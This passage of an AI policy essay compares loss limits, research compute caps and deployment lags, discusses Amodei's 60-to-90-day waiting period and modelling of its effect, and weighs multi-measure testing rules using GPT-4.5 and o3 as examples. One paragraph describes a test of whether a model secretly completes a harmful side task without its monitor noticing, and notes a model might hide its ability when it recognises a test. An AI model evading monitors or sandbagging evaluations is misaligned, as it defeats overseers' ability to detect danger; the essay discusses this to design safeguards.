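A deployment lag, Stein-Perlman's second choice, addresses this by keeping the newest models out of AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a lag of a certain number of months, during which researchers may use only older models or models no more capable than those. It distinguishes a lag from a freeze, which bars any model above a set capability level from helping with AI research. A lag can be based on dates alone, but a freeze again requires a measure of capability.

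| Policy | What companies may not do | What can build up meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Loss limit | Train base models below a certain loss | Better training methods |
| Research compute cap | Use more than a fixed share of compute to improve capabilities | Chips that companies could return to research |
| Deployment lag | Use their newest models for AI research | Models more capable than those in use |

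As the table shows, Stein-Perlman's alternatives have overhangs too. If a compute cap ended, a company could return its chips to research almost immediately. If a lag ended, it could start using models it had already trained. Larsen and colleagues think a loss limit would create slightly less overhang than a cap on general capability, because companies could keep using post-training improvements instead of saving them up.

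elifland and romeo consider compute caps about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, though they say they could easily change their minds. Ignoring politics, they would combine them, because a compute cap has an immediate effect and a lag or freeze has longer-term benefits. They were responding to Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who prefers blocking the internal use of new models. They think the options are close enough that advocates should support whichever is significantly more feasible.

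Both policies would need much the same inspection. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that a company could evade almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on chips nobody monitors. To confirm that researchers aren't using a new model, an auditor would need to know what all the company's chips are doing. That would take more work than checking the loss of a few base models, but it would also reveal RL and unpublished experiments that a loss limit doesn't cover.

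### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a short deployment lag, under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. Anthropic has committed to a lag of 14 days. Amodei calls the lag "a control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reaction, because it would interrupt the cycle in which each model helps to build the next.

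The waiting period, described as a speed limit on self-improvement, is one of five principles Amodei proposes for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it fourth, after risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The fifth is a broader principle of pacing the frontier.

The rule would delay superintelligence only modestly, because research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added the rule to the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

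Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster than the last one did, and researchers have to wait 60 days for it. They keep working at the old pace in the meantime, so they lose only the extra 20%, or 12 days' worth of work at that pace. With the new model they can make that up in 10 days, so the wait delays their research by 10 days, not 60. A dozen such waits would delay it by about four months, or longer if each new model brought a larger improvement.

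Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had spoken of gaining a year or two, which this wait would not provide. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Since the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, he concludes a domestic slowdown probably isn't enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

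The wait may be more useful for the testing it allows than for the delay itself. Results from capability tests often arrive after a company has begun using a model internally. A wait of 60 days would give evaluators time to test the model before the company used it to help design its successor, though 14 days might be too short for trials with human participants. The rule would also have to require the company to respond to bad results, because otherwise it could use the model as soon as the period ended.

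### Anthropic's combination of measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track other measures as well. Faisal lists these measures as a capability index for the finished model, direct tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. 机器之心 adds how much people remain involved in that research. Embedded evaluators would check the results on unreleased models, and Amodei's wait would give them time to do it.

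Tests of monitor evasion would provide direct evidence on Kaplan's disagreement with OpenAI. In one design, testers could give a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and record how often it completes the harmful one without the monitor noticing. As base models improve, this rate should stay level or fall if Kaplan is right that monitors keep pace, and rise if Pachocki is right to worry. The test would have to include tasks that the model can do without written reasoning. A model that recognised the test might also hide its ability.

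Each addition covers something that loss misses. The capability index reflects RL, and the measure of research speed should reveal progress that builds up while companies wait. But a rule with several measures has to specify how to combine them. Suppose there are four measures with independent errors, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a dangerous model. If any one of them can stop development, a harmless model has a 34% chance of being stopped by mistake. If development stops only when all four raise an alarm, a dangerous model has only a 41% chance of being stopped. It makes more sense to use loss to decide when to test a model, and the test results to decide what happens next.

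Comparing GPT-4.5 with o3 shows how such a two-stage rule could work. GPT-4.5 had the lower pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index, against 137 for GPT-4.5. The table uses an invented loss threshold of 0.89, which only GPT-4.5 crossed, and an invented capability limit of 145.

| Rule | Effect on GPT-4.5 | Effect on o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the loss threshold stops development | Stops it | None |
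| Crossing the loss threshold prompts tests, and a score above 145 stops development | Prompts tests, then allows it | None |
| A large amount of new RL also prompts tests | Prompts tests, then allows it | Prompts tests, then stops it |

The second rule corrects the mistake about GPT-4.5 but requires one round of tests. It still doesn't cover o3, because a model has to cross the first threshold to reach the second stage. The third rule covers o3, but someone has to define a large amount of RL. Regulators could measure it by the compute used, or they could require quick capability tests at intervals during post-training and a full set whenever the score rose by, say, 5 points. o1 scored 142.5, so testing it would have shown how close OpenAI already was to the limit.

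GPT-4.5's result would apply only to the version that OpenAI tested. If OpenAI later trained the same base model to reason at length, as it had trained o1 and o3, it would need to test the new version. Someone who stole the base model could do the same training without any tests. Crossing the loss threshold should therefore also require the company to protect the base model more strongly, even if the finished model passes its tests.
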